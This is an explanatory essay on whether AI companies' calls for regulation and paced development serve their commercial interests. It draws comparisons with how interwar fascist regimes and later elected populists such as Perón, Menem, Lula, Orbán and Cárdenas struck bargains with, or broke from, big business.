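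They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. The score depends on the test text and on how each laboratory divides it into pieces, so companies' scores are hard to compare. It also misses gains from training a model to reason step by step. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes both problems, and outsiders can't check the company's published scores. A regulator would need its own tests to enforce a limit based on perplexity.

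"Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote that night, in a post that Common Dreams reproduces in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups never had to meet. Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and bootleggers had money to support it.

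The historian Gabriel Kolko had argued more broadly in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large American firms of the early twentieth century turned to federal regulation to suppress competition after mergers failed to do so. The big meat packers, for example, supported federal inspection in 1906 because it reassured foreign buyers and burdened small packers more than large ones. Kolko's critics answer that many firms fought such laws until they saw they would lose, and that a company may help write a law it never wanted.

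Kolko also argued that big business often preferred one federal rule to many state ones. On that point, Leading the Future is closer than Anthropic to the meat packers he described. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also argues against a "50-state patchwork" of rules for today's AI. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask for a federal law that states can't exceed and that shields it from such liability.

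*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and tell the others, who would pause related work too until they had adequate precautions. This scheme is the nearest thing in the debate to a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to restrict output, usually to raise prices. Without an exemption, it might break antitrust law.

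The companies' behavior in 2026 looks little like a cartel's. Brockman and Amodei funded opposing super PACs. A cartel also wouldn't work without Google, one of the largest producers, which kept releasing frontier models, including four between mid-October and 18 November.

Bannon also accused the companies of building "a moat", and this part of his charge is stronger. Le Pogam argues that only rich laboratories can afford the lawyers that frontier rules require, so the incumbents will write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up would lose that protection once it grew large enough to compete with Anthropic. Under the draft bill, laboratories might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judge them, which invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it should control. thezvi, who wants stricter rules than Amodei,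 adds that laboratories have so far given their embedded evaluators less access than they promised.

The leading companies would also gain from the type of limit they propose. Suppose a company is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival. If it delays its next model by six weeks on its own, its lead falls to 48 days. If a law makes both companies wait six weeks, its lead stays at 90 days. Under a pause with a fixed ceiling, the rival would catch up in 90 days. A purely selfish leader would therefore prefer a legally required delay to a voluntary one, and either to a long pause.

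Amodei's position fits that pattern, but he could also be entirely sincere, because a careful company will fall behind unless its rivals follow the same rules. OpenAI likewise argues that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind their competitors.

The delays and staff moves the companies have already accepted are better evidence, though most are self-reported. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and said this hurt its competitive position.

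These sacrifices are real but limited. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, according to UA.News, and Amodei calls his company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also released two new frontier models earlier in November. The company's shares rose the day Amodei announced the delay, by 5% in one report and more than 10% in another, though they were recovering from a fall the week before. OpenAI paused after a series of security incidents, so it may have had little choice.

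The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic believes in pacing AI development and would also profit from some versions of it. A harder test of that belief would be whether it supported a threshold low enough to stop its own next model while letting competitors catch up. A pause would put every leading laboratory in that position, which may be why many people support one on principle but no rich supporter stands to profit from it.

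## Did fascist and ultranationalist movements ally with big business?

Nationalist movements that denounced big business took power in Italy and Germany between the world wars, and army officers with similar views came to control much of Japanese policy. All ended up working with large firms, and none carried out its early anti-capitalist programme. The popular account that big business put fascists in power to serve its own interests fits Italian landowners fairly well, German industrialists rather badly, and Japanese industrialists hardly at all.

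### Italy before the March on Rome

Benito Mussolini, a former socialist editor, founded the Fascist movement in March 1919. Its programme that June called for an eight-hour day, a minimum wage, a role for workers in running factories, a heavy tax on capital and the seizure of 85% of war profits. Few industrialists had much reason to worry about it, because the Fascists won no seats in that November's election and many of their branches closed.

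The Socialists won 32.3% of the vote and became the largest party. Their revolutionary wing was in charge and wanted "to do as in Russia". In September 1920 workers occupied factories across the country, and in local elections later that year the Socialists went from controlling 300 town councils to 2,100. Landowners feared a Soviet-style seizure of their land and didn't expect the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, to protect them, because he stayed neutral in labour disputes.

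Mussolini rebuilt his movement to fight the Socialists. Fascist squads drove from the towns into the countryside, beat and killed labourers and socialists, and forced left-wing councils to resign. Landowners' associations armed and paid many of these squads. Such bargains are usually hard to prove, but in February 1921, twenty months before Mussolini took office, the prefect of Pavia, the government's chief official in that province, recorded one: "In exchange for the financial support, the Fasci offer protection against peasant strikes." *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) quotes similar reports from Vicenza and Rome.

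Leading industrialists were slower to support the Fascists. Some gave them money, but many would have preferred a conservative government with Fascists as junior partners. Giolitti hoped for something similar when he put Fascist candidates on his electoral list in 1921. By then Mussolini was dropping the 1919 programme. In a speech at Udine in September 1922, he said he had had enough of a state that ran railways, carried the post and sold insurance.

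A month later about 25,000 of his blackshirts marched on Rome. The prime minister, Luigi Facta, wanted to send troops against them, but the king refused and asked Mussolini to form a government. Landowners had helped make the Fascists strong enough to attempt the march, but the king's decision put Mussolini in office.

### War deaths and the fear of socialism

Historians have long argued about whether fear of socialism caused fascism. Ernst Nolte and several Marxist historians thought it did. Renzo De Felice saw fascism as the movement of a rising middle class that the old politics had shut out, and William Brustein argued that people who voted Fascist in 1921 were probably not reacting to a "Red Menace".

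Acemoglu and colleagues studied this question using election results from 5,775 Italian municipalities, many of which they recovered from old newspapers and local archives. They could not just check whether towns that voted Socialist in 1919 later had more Fascists, because left-wing towns were likely both to vote Socialist in 1919 and to reject the Fascists afterwards. This would hide even a strong backlash against socialism.

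They therefore used deaths in the First World War, which had raised the Socialist vote for reasons unrelated to a town's earlier politics. The Socialists had opposed the war, and towns that lost more foot soldiers swung towards them in 1919. Before 1919 these towns had not differed consistently from others in politics, economy or population. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of greater support for the Socialists by comparing towns with many and few deaths.

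The Fascists later opened more branches, committed more violence and won more votes in places where war deaths had boosted the Socialists. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that fear of socialism accounts for most of the Fascist violence of the early 1920s and about a quarter of the rise in the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1924.

The evidence mostly counts against the idea that war deaths produced nationalists directly, without any fear of socialism. Towns with more deaths did not give more votes to the Nationalist party in 1919 or build more war memorials. Where the Socialists were weak, war deaths did not predict fascism. Two other hardships that had helped the Socialists, a drought and the Spanish flu, gave weaker results, with some link to the Fascist vote in 1924 but none to Fascist violence.

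The study also offers evidence on who funded the Fascists. In 1920 and 1921, a boost to the Socialists led to a stronger Fascist reaction in places with a landowners' association. By the 1924 election, these associations made no difference to the Fascist vote, but the reaction was stronger in places with more entrepreneurs and people living off investments. Where local elites of either kind were strong, a higher Socialist vote also made large donations to the Fascists more likely. The researchers trust these results less than their main ones, because places with organised landowners may have differed from others in many ways.

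Most of the Fascists' new voters had not been Socialists. The Fascists won 4.67 million votes in 1924. The Socialists had lost about 780,000 since 1919, so even if all of those voters had switched to the Fascists, they would have made up only 17% of the Fascist total. The Catholic party and the traditional right lost 2.16 million. Because the Fascists were growing mainly at the expense of conservatives, they had little reason to keep promising a tax on capital.

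Landowners' money seems to have been important to the Fascists, because it arrived when the movement was close to collapse and paid for the violence that revived it. This evidence doesn't show that the movement would have failed without the money.

### Mussolini's terms with industry

In government, Mussolini gave investors more or less the opposite of the 1919 programme. His first finance minister, the economist Alberto De Stefani, cut public spending, abolished inheritance tax within families and ended the state's monopoly on life insurance. The government also handed the telephone networks to private firms and scrapped Giolitti's rule that shareholders must register their names, a rule that would have made their wealth easier to tax.

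Business leaders turned against De Stefani in 1925, when he restricted share speculation. That July Mussolini replaced him with Giuseppe Volpi, a rich financier. Industrialists could still help bring down a minister at this stage.

Italian industrialists made their main bargain with the Fascist regime in October 1925, at the Palazzo Vidoni in Rome. Confindustria, the employers' federation, agreed to negotiate only with Fascist unions, which in turn recognised Confindustria as the sole representative of industry. The pact also abolished the elected committees through which workers had bargained inside factories. A law of 1926 then banned strikes. Employers faced less unrest, and the Fascists gained a monopoly on organising workers that they had failed to win by persuasion.

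The limits of the bargain became clear within a year. In August 1926, when the British pound was worth about 150 lire, Mussolini announced at Pesaro that he would defend the currency to the last. He wanted to return to roughly 90, the rate when he took office, largely for prestige. Exporters thought it unsafe to strengthen the lira beyond 120 to the pound, and Volpi had also hoped for a weaker lira. The government fixed the rate at 92.46 in December 1927.

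A mill that sold cloth in London for £1,000 would have received 150,000 lire in the summer of 1926 and 92,460 at the new rate, a fall of 38%. The regime compensated employers by cutting wages 10% to 20%. If the mill had spent 60,000 lire on wages, a 20% cut would have saved it 12,000 lire, only about a fifth of its lost revenue. Cheaper imported cotton would have offset a little more of the loss.

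Steel and electricity companies gained from the revaluation because they sold mostly at home and bought coal abroad. Mussolini had therefore not turned against business as a whole, but he had overruled the exporters and his own finance minister on the most important economic decision of the decade. He then used his control of the unions to pass part of the cost to workers.

### Nazi promises and Nazi money

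In its 25 points of February 1920, the Nazi party promised to abolish unearned income, confiscate war profits, nationalise trusts and make large firms share their profits. Gottfried Feder, who helped to write them, distinguished productive industry from finance, which he considered parasitic and blamed on Jews. *How Socialist were the National Socialists?* argues that Nazi ideology never fundamentally threatened private property, even at its most "socialist". That is broadly right, although nationalising trusts would have taken property from their owners. The party never withdrew the 25 points, but in 1928 Hitler announced that its plan to expropriate land was aimed only at Jewish speculators.

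The brothers Gregor and Otto Strasser took the anti-capitalist promises more seriously. Otto left the party in 1930 after quarrelling with Hitler over socialism. Gregor, who ran the party's organisation, resigned his posts in December 1932 in a dispute over whether to join a government that Hitler would not lead. The party's best-known critics of capitalism had therefore lost their influence before Hitler became chancellor.

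After the Second World War, many people assumed that big business had financed the Nazis' rise. American judges at Nuremberg had convicted the industrialists Friedrich Flick and Alfried Krupp, and the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen had put his name to a memoir called *I Paid Hitler*. The historian Henry Turner began challenging this view in the late 1960s and continued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). He found that only a handful of prominent businessmen made substantial donations before 1933. Those who did often gave to several right-wing parties as a hedge, and the Nazis largely financed themselves.

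Turner's account is plausible because members' dues could have paid for the party's propaganda without Thyssen's money. The party had 800,000 members by 1931. If each had paid one mark a month, it would have collected 9.6 million marks a year, more than three times what industrialists pledged at their most famous meeting with Hitler.

Turner's critics questioned both his reading of the evidence and his emphasis. Dirk Stegmann thought heavy industry had helped the Nazis more than Turner allowed. David Abraham put less weight on donations and argued that business groups had wrecked Weimar democracy by failing to agree on a government to support. Joachim Petzold stressed the intrigues that led to Hitler's appointment. In November 1932, just after the Nazis had lost 34 seats, a group of businessmen petitioned President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. In January 1933 the banker Kurt von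 Schröder lent his house in Cologne for a secret meeting between Hitler and the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who then helped bring Hitler into office.

The use of Schröder's house may have helped Hitler more than any donation. But Hindenburg ignored the petition at first and appointed a general, Kurt von Schleicher, as chancellor. When he appointed Hitler at the end of January, he was responding mainly to Papen and other conservative politicians. Turner's central finding has held up fairly well: a few businessmen helped Hitler reach powerful people, but big business's money did not win him his voters, and most of its leaders had not chosen him. *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021) cites the historian Peter Hayes's observation that very few studies still describe industrialists and bankers as enthusiastic about Nazi economic policy.

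### What investors thought a Nazi connection was worth

Stock prices are another way to judge how close big business and the Nazis were. In *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth studied 751 firms listed in Berlin. They counted a businessman as connected if he had given money to the Nazi party, Hitler or Hermann Göring, had signed the petition to Hindenburg, or had belonged to or funded one of two groups that advised the Nazis on economics. They traced every executive and supervisory board seat these men held, and compared the firms' share prices on about the tenth of each month.

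They found 115 connected firms, about one in seven. Their average market value was 42 million marks, against 8 million for the others, and together they made up more than half of the market by value. Between November 1932 and January 1933, connected and unconnected shares rose at almost the same rate. Over the next two months, as Hitler took office and crushed the Communists, connected shares rose by about 7% while the rest barely moved.

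Ferguson and Voth found that connected firms still had an advantage of between 5% and 8% after allowing for size, dividends, industry and likely orders from rearmament. Most of the advantage came after 10 February, when the new government began to look permanent.

The chemicals group IG Farben gave 400,000 marks to the Nazi campaign in February 1933. Ferguson and Voth attribute 86 million marks of the later rise in its market value to its Nazi connection, or 215 marks for each mark donated. This figure reflects what investors expected the connection to be worth, and nobody has established how much of it the company earned.

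"Betting on Hitler" concludes that big business was closer to the Nazis than recent historians had accepted. The number of links supports this, but the figure for half the market needs some care, because a banker who signed the petition and sat on ten boards would make ten firms connected, even if none of them had given the party any money. The sample also includes firms whose only link was a fundraising meeting held after Hitler became chancellor, though without them connected firms still have a 6.5% advantage in stock returns. Turner studied who paid for the Nazis' rise, and those may not be the same firms that investors expected to benefit from it.

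Connected firms accounted for 93% of the market's total gain between mid-January and mid-March. If investors had thought Hitler would be good for business in general, shares in unconnected firms should have risen too. Investors seem to have expected a government that would reward its friends, and such a government can also punish firms.

Firms were more likely to have Nazi links in regions where the Communists were strong, and less likely where the Nazis polled well. As in Italy, fear of the left seems to have drawn businessmen to the Nazis more than the party's popularity did.

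### The fundraising meeting and the purge

On 20 February 1933, three weeks after becoming chancellor, Hitler met leading industrialists and financiers at Göring's residence. He attacked communism and said private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. After he left, Göring asked for money for the March election, which he said would "surely be the last one for the next 10 years". The banker Hjalmar Schacht then set up a campaign fund of three million marks.

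The guests paid and soon got much of what they wanted. The government dissolved the unions in May and jailed many of their members. In the mid-1930s it also sold state holdings in steel, mining, shipyards and banks. Schacht became economics minister in 1934 and soon removed Feder, a senior official in the ministry.

In the purge that began on 30 June 1934, Hitler had Gregor Strasser murdered, along with Ernst Röhm and other leaders of the party's paramilitary wing, the SA. Some SA men had been demanding a "second revolution" against the old elites, so industrialists had reason to be relieved. But Hitler acted mainly to satisfy the army, which saw the SA as a rival, so the purge is weak evidence of a bargain with business.

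### Could a German firm refuse?

Owners kept their factories and could earn large profits under the Nazis, but historians disagree about how much else they controlled. Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that firms still had ample room to choose what to produce and where to invest. Even for war projects, the state usually offered a choice of contracts instead of giving orders. It might promise to buy a factory's output at a price that covered the costs, or build the factory itself and lease it to the firm. Buchheim also reports in *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, a collection he edited, that firms kept a high degree of autonomy.

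Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, called the main claims of this argument half-truths.

| Buchheim and Scherner's claim | Hayes's objection |
|---|---|
| The state regulated industry unsystematically and never planned the economy centrally | By 1938 it rationed every factor of production, and from 1942 its controls were almost airtight |
| It generally respected property and contracts, so firms could turn down an offer without suffering for it | A few spectacular seizures frightened the firms that escaped them |
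| Firms kept much of their freedom to invest according to long-term commercial prospects | Between 1937 and 1942 many executives changed their view of what would pay, to match the party's aims |

The regime forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers as early as 1933, and in 1934 Schacht compelled private companies to fund a new producer of synthetic petrol. In 1937 the state virtually confiscated the steel industry's iron-ore fields at Salzgitter for a new state company, the Hermann Göring Works. Steelmakers resisted until Göring indicated he would use economic sabotage laws against anyone who opposed him.

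After that, threats were often enough. In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that if private firms failed to carry out his rearmament plan, "the state will assume full control of business". Hayes quotes a private memorandum of October 1938, apparently by Ernst Poensgen, the head of Germany's largest steel company. The writer warned that if the state found industry's performance unsatisfactory, "an expropriation will not be avoidable". By 1941, when the regime set up a company to exploit captured oil fields, the private firms invited to join simply paid their share, partly because they wanted some of the profits.

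Hayes adds that historians should look at what firms wanted to do but could not. The state capped dividends, raised the tax on company profits from 20% in 1935 to 55% in 1942, and controlled access to steel, machinery and labour. Companies piled up large reserves because they had few permitted ways to spend them. Even a firm with plenty of money needed a steel allocation to build, so it could build only what the regime wanted.

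Buchheim and Scherner make a good point that a state relying on force would not have needed to offer such generous contracts. Hayes accepts that the regime preferred rewards, because it wanted firms' expertise. But a lack of open coercion is consistent both with firms being free and with their being thoroughly frightened. Private papers like Poensgen's can help to distinguish the two, and they support Hayes's view, at least for the largest companies. He allows that his opponents' account may fit small ones better. Their reply, also called *Corporate freedom of action in Nazi Germany* (2009), appeared in the same issue of the bulletin as his lecture.

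On either view, the regime set the goals. Firms negotiated over how to meet them and on what terms, but they had no say in whether Germany would prepare for war.

State pressure does not excuse the many firms that took over Jewish businesses at very low prices and later used slave labour. According to Jewish Book Council's review of Hayes's latest book, *Profits and Persecution*, he thinks Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil" suits Germany's corporate leaders better than Adolf Eichmann, the official she applied it to.

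### Japan's army and the zaibatsu

No mass fascist party took power in Japan, and some historians refuse to call its regime fascist. Others follow the political theorist Maruyama Masao, who described a fascism imposed from above by the army and the bureaucracy. Either way, many Japanese ultranationalists hated the *zaibatsu*, the family-owned conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that dominated banking, mining and trade.

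Kita Ikki wrote their most influential programme in 1919. He wanted the military to suspend the constitution, limit each family's property to one million yen and nationalise companies above a certain size. Young officers passed his book around. Some extremists turned to murder, and in March 1932 a member of a nationalist sect shot Dan Takuma, the head of Mitsui, whom the right accused of profiting from speculation against the yen.

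Mitsui responded by giving large sums to charity, selling shares in some of its companies to the public and moving family members out of prominent posts. It also made regular payments to right-wing activists, including Kita. The payments were a form of accommodation, but they look more like protection money than an investment in a future government.

In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, seized the region from China without their government's approval. They set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, and announced that they would keep the zaibatsu out. They wanted an economy that served national defence, without the poverty and class conflict they blamed on capitalism at home. They planned one state-directed company for each major industry and expected much of the money to come from the South Manchuria Railway, which the Japanese government half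 owned.

The ban was never complete. Mitsui and Mitsubishi lent money to the new state in 1932, and other investors bought bonds issued by the state and the railway. But private firms were reluctant to build factories where officers might set their prices. The railway could not pay for everything, and the army had few people who knew how to run a steelworks or make vehicles.

In February 1936 young officers influenced by Kita tried to overthrow the government and killed the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had resisted higher military spending. The army's leaders suppressed the revolt and executed Kita the following year. As in Germany, the most radical critics of capital were killed by their own side, though the Japanese army was punishing a mutiny rather than trying to help business.

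By 1937 the army wanted a huge expansion of heavy industry in Manchuria within five years, and it turned to Nissan. Nissan was also a conglomerate, but a new one, and its founder, Ayukawa Yoshisuke, had sold its shares to thousands of small investors. Officers could therefore tell themselves they were not dealing with a zaibatsu family. At the end of the year, Nissan moved its headquarters to Manchukuo and became the Manchuria Heavy Industries Development Corporation. The Manchukuo government took half the shares and guaranteed private shareholders a return. Ayukawa wanted to move partly because new Japanese taxes had hit holding companies hard.

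The army got an experienced manager, but much less money than it had hoped. Ayukawa had planned to raise capital in the United States, but Japan's war with China made that almost impossible. The army continued to interfere, and he resigned in 1942.

In Japan, the state overrode business on some important matters. In 1938, parliament put electricity generation and transmission under state management, despite the power companies' protests. It also passed a mobilisation law that let the government control prices, labour and dividends. But when planners proposed in 1940 to separate the management of firms from their ownership, business leaders denounced the idea as communist and got it weakened. Police arrested some of the planners as suspected communists. Industrialists then ran many of the associations that allocated wartime materials. The four largest zaibatsu held about a tenth of Japan's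 corporate capital in 1937 and about a quarter by the end of the war.

### Who needed whom

Each movement turned to business for what it lacked, which helps explain why the bargains came at different times. The Fascists of 1920 had very little money and few supporters, so landowners could do a lot to help them gain power. By 1932 the Nazis already had millions of voters but needed someone to persuade Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor, and conservative politicians did more of that than industrialists. Most German firms came to terms with Hitler after he took office. The Kwantung Army had already conquered Manchuria when it asked Nissan for help.

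Once the movements governed, they had more influence over business than business had over them. In Italy and Germany, employers welcomed the end of free unions and left-wing parties, but dictatorship also removed employers' means of resisting the government. An Italian industrialist who disliked Giolitti's policies in 1920 could support another party, but by 1927 an exporter who disliked the exchange rate had no other party to support. The businessmen who pledged money at Göring's residence were in effect helping to fund the abolition of the elections in which their money had given them influence. Japanese firms probably kept more power because Japan never had a single dictator, and business could still find allies in parliament and the bureaucracy.

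Both European regimes needed factories to keep producing, so owners could usually bargain over prices and profits, but they had much less success with exchange rates, rearmament or war. Early support for a regime did not protect them. Thyssen, one of Hitler's first big donors, broke with him and fled Germany in 1939, and the regime confiscated his fortune.

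## Have elected populists broken with business or made terms with it?

Elected populists have done both, often at the same time. In most of the cases in the table, they attacked one part of business in a way that helped another. Unlike interwar dictators, most of these politicians faced elections, opposition parties and companies that could complain in public, so their records are a better guide to how populists might treat AI companies in a democracy. The outcomes vary widely, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

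| Case | Decision | Businesses that lost | Businesses that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Party, United States, 1896 | Backed the Democratic candidate and his promise of free silver | Banks and other lenders, had he won | Silver-mine owners, had he won |
| Juan Perón, Argentina, 1946 | Put grain exports under state control | Landowners and grain traders | Manufacturers selling at home |
| Carlos Menem, Argentina, 1989 | Gave the economy ministry to a grain trader's executives | Manufacturers that relied on protection | Buyers of state companies |
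| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil, 2002 | Promised to honour debts and contracts | None directly | Holders of Brazilian debt |
| Viktor Orbán, Hungary, 2010 | Taxed banks heavily | Mostly foreign-owned banks | Hungarian owners who later bought some of them |
| Lázaro Cárdenas, Mexico, 1938 | Expropriated the oil industry | Foreign oil companies | Mexican firms that used cheap fuel |
| Britain after the 2016 referendum | Left the European single market | Carmakers, banks and many exporters | Few large firms |

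### The People's Party and the silver mines

Farmers in the American South and West founded the People's Party in the early 1890s, when falling crop prices were making their debts harder to pay. Its 1892 platform called for public ownership of the railways and telegraphs, a graduated income tax and the free coinage of silver. Its presidential candidate won about a million votes that year, or 8.5% of the total.

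In 1896 the Democrats took up free silver and nominated William Jennings Bryan. The People's Party had to choose between splitting the silver vote and giving up its independence, and it nominated Bryan too. But it rejected his running mate, Arthur Sewall, who was a shipbuilder, bank president and railway director, and nominated Tom Watson of Georgia instead.

Free silver had some rich supporters, including mine owners. The government would have coined silver at a ratio of 16 ounces to one of gold, while the market ratio was roughly 30 to one, so a mine owner could have turned about 53 cents' worth of silver into a dollar. Farmers wanted the same law because more dollars would raise crop prices and make their debts easier to repay. Mine owners helped pay for Bryan's campaign, but they had no similar financial reason to support public railways.

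Most of big business backed the Republican William McKinley. His campaign manager, the industrialist Mark Hanna, asked banks for 0.25% of their capital and raised at least $3.5 million, several times what Bryan had. Standard Oil alone gave about $250,000. McKinley won by 51% to 47%. The money surely helped, but factory workers had little reason to vote for higher food prices, and many voters blamed the Democrats for the depression that had begun in 1893.

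The People's Party never recovered, although the country adopted some of its demands in 1913, including a federal income tax and the direct election of senators. In 1896 the Democrats had centred their campaign on the one demand that suited some wealthy donors. Supporters of an AI pause run a similar risk with today's Democrats, who have taken up the issue of data centres much more readily than a halt to training.

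### Two Peronists, two kinds of capital

Juan Perón, an army colonel who had built up Argentina's unions as labour secretary, won the presidency in February 1946. The main industrialists' association had supported his opponents, but his government still did a great deal for manufacturers and made grain exporters pay for much of it.

A new state agency, IAPI, bought grain from farmers at fixed prices and sold it abroad for much more while Europe was short of food. The government used the profits to support industry and public spending, and protected factories from imports. Miguel Miranda, a tinplate manufacturer, ran the central bank and much of economic policy. Cheap food left workers with more money to spend on manufacturers' goods. But Perón didn't forgive the industrialists who had opposed him. His government took over their association and later dissolved it, then worked with a friendlier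 one.

Grain exports paid for the fuel and machinery the factories needed, so this arrangement couldn't last once export earnings fell. Farmers had little reason to plant more, world prices dropped, and bad droughts followed. Perón began paying farmers more, passed a law to attract foreign investors in 1953, and in 1955 signed a contract with a subsidiary of Standard Oil of California to drill in Patagonia. Many nationalists were outraged. The army overthrew him that September, before Congress had approved the contract.

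Carlos Menem ran as a Peronist in 1989 and promised a huge wage rise. When he took office that July, prices were rising by nearly 200% a month. He gave the economy ministry to Miguel Roig, a former executive of Bunge and Born, the grain-trading group that Peronists had long treated as an enemy. Roig died within a week, and Menem replaced him with another of the group's executives, Néstor Rapanelli.

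This was an unusually clear case of accommodation, since a company's own people moved into the ministry. Menem got their expertise and signaled to investors that he had changed sides. Hyperinflation had also left him very few options, so business pressure can't explain the whole reversal. Bunge and Born didn't keep control for long, because Rapanelli resigned in December as inflation surged again. But Menem continued in the same direction, selling the telephone company, the national airline and most of the state oil company, opening the country to imports and, in 1991, tying the peso to the dollar.

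Argentine voters re-elected Carlos Menem in 1995 with about half the vote. He had broken his promise on wages but had ended hyperinflation, which most of them probably cared about more. Voters might also re-elect a populist who dropped a promised AI pause if he brought down the cost of living.

### Lula's letter to the Brazilian people

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former metalworker and strike leader, had lost three presidential elections in Brazil before he ran again in 2002. Many scholars don't consider him a populist, but his party had often attacked bankers and at times called for Brazil to stop paying its foreign debt. As he rose in the polls, investors sold Brazilian bonds and the currency fell.

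In June Lula published a "Letter to the Brazilian People", promising to respect contracts and to run whatever budget surplus was needed to keep the debt under control. He had also chosen a textile magnate, José Alencar, as his running mate. He won with 61% of the vote.

The letter did not calm investors at once, and the currency kept falling until October. Investors seem to have waited to see what he would do. He appointed Henrique Meirelles, a former head of BankBoston, to run the central bank, and raised the target for the budget surplus before interest payments from 3.75% to 4.25% of GDP. His party expelled four of its members of Congress after they opposed his cuts to civil servants' pensions.

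Lula kept much of his social programme. Bolsa Família, which paid poor families who sent their children to school and clinics, reached about 11 million households by 2006 and cost less than 1% of GDP. Inequality fell during his presidency, partly because of high commodity prices.

Lula had given up the demand that worried investors most, the threat to stop paying the debt, and kept one that cost them very little, Bolsa Família. An AI pause is much more like the first than the second. A government that wanted to reassure technology investors would therefore probably give up the pause first and keep protections for children or payments to displaced workers.

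### Orbán's banks and carmakers

Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and quickly imposed a levy of about 0.5% a year on the assets of large banks. A bank that earned 1% on €10 billion of assets would have paid half of its €100 million profit, and banks owed the levy even if they lost money. Foreigners owned most of the sector. Many Hungarians had mortgages in Swiss francs, and their repayments had risen sharply when the forint fell.

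Orbán wanted Hungarians to own more than half of the banking sector. EuropeNow's *Business and Populism in Europe (and Beyond)* (2022) describes how his government used legislation to make foreign banks unprofitable, until many sold to local owners it controlled more directly. Hungary also had to reduce its deficit, and taxing foreign banks was more popular than cutting pensions.

Carmakers got very different treatment. Foreign companies' share of turnover in computers, electronics and cars had grown to more than 80% by the end of the 2000s, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A Hungarian businessman friendly to Orbán could buy a bank more easily than he could replace Audi's engineers or customers. Orbán offered manufacturers subsidies, a corporate tax rate of 9% (the lowest in the European Union) and, from 2018, a law that let employers request up to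 400 hours of overtime a year from each worker.

The sociologist Scheiring (2021), in *Dependent development and authoritarian state capitalism*, describes an alliance between Hungarian capitalists, multinational companies and nationalist politicians. He traces it partly to a revolt by Hungarian owners who had done badly out of the country's dependence on foreign investment. In *National capitalism in Orbán's Hungary*, published in Green European Journal, he explains that many of these owners had sided with Orbán's party, Fidesz, while it was still in opposition. Because Orbán came to power with this group behind him, he didn't need to abandon an anti-business programme once in office, and he used the state to help them.

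It is less clear that this helped the country. *The Accumulative State*, a chapter by Scheiring, finds that Orbán's system supported favoured owners but did not produce lasting industrial progress.

IEP, a Berlin institute for European policy, reported in 2024 that most foreign firms in Hungary, especially German ones, had also profited from the investment conditions. It gave this as the reason European debates had paid little attention to the economic effects of Hungary's weakening rule of law. By then the European Commission had frozen important EU funds for the country.

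After a decade of supporting German manufacturers, Orbán's government also attracted East Asian battery makers, according to LeftEast's *Hungary's reindustrialization*. The largest project is a €7.3 billion factory that the Chinese company CATL announced for Debrecen in 2022. To attract such firms, the government changed some regulations and chose not to enforce others. Orbán had spent years campaigning for national sovereignty, but he welcomed foreign capital when it brought factories. A nationalist government could make the same exception for a foreign company that wanted to build a data centre.

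### Breaks that lasted

Foreign companies produced nearly all of Mexico's oil when its oil workers went on strike in 1937. A labour board awarded the workers about 26 million pesos in higher pay and benefits, and the Supreme Court upheld the award on 1 March 1938. The companies refused to comply fully, and President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them on 18 March.

The companies organised a boycott of Mexican oil and made it hard for Mexico to get tankers and equipment. Mexico sold oil to Germany and Italy instead. Cárdenas held out. The US government wanted a friendly neighbour as war approached, and it eventually negotiated a settlement. Most of the American companies received about $24 million between them, a small fraction of what they had claimed.

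Cárdenas had several advantages. Nobody could move the oilfields abroad, Mexican workers already knew how to run them, and the companies had few friends in Mexico. He also broke with only one part of business. Mexican manufacturers later benefited from cheap fuel from the state oil company, and Cárdenas slowed his land reform after 1938. His party then chose a successor, Manuel Ávila Camacho, who was much friendlier to business.

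Cárdenas's expropriation of the oil companies is the clearest case of a populist defeating powerful companies, but he wanted Mexico to own the industry and its workers to earn more, not to stop drilling. A populist who seized an AI company might likewise keep training its models under state ownership.

Brexit came closer to a break with big business as a whole. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, four in five members of the CBI, the main employers' federation, said staying would be best for their business. Voters chose to leave by 52% to 48%. Theresa May and then Boris Johnson decided to leave the single market and customs union too, which the ballot paper had not mentioned. Johnson summed up his attitude as "F**k Business", according to Marxist Sociology Blog's *Populism and the limits of business power* (2022).

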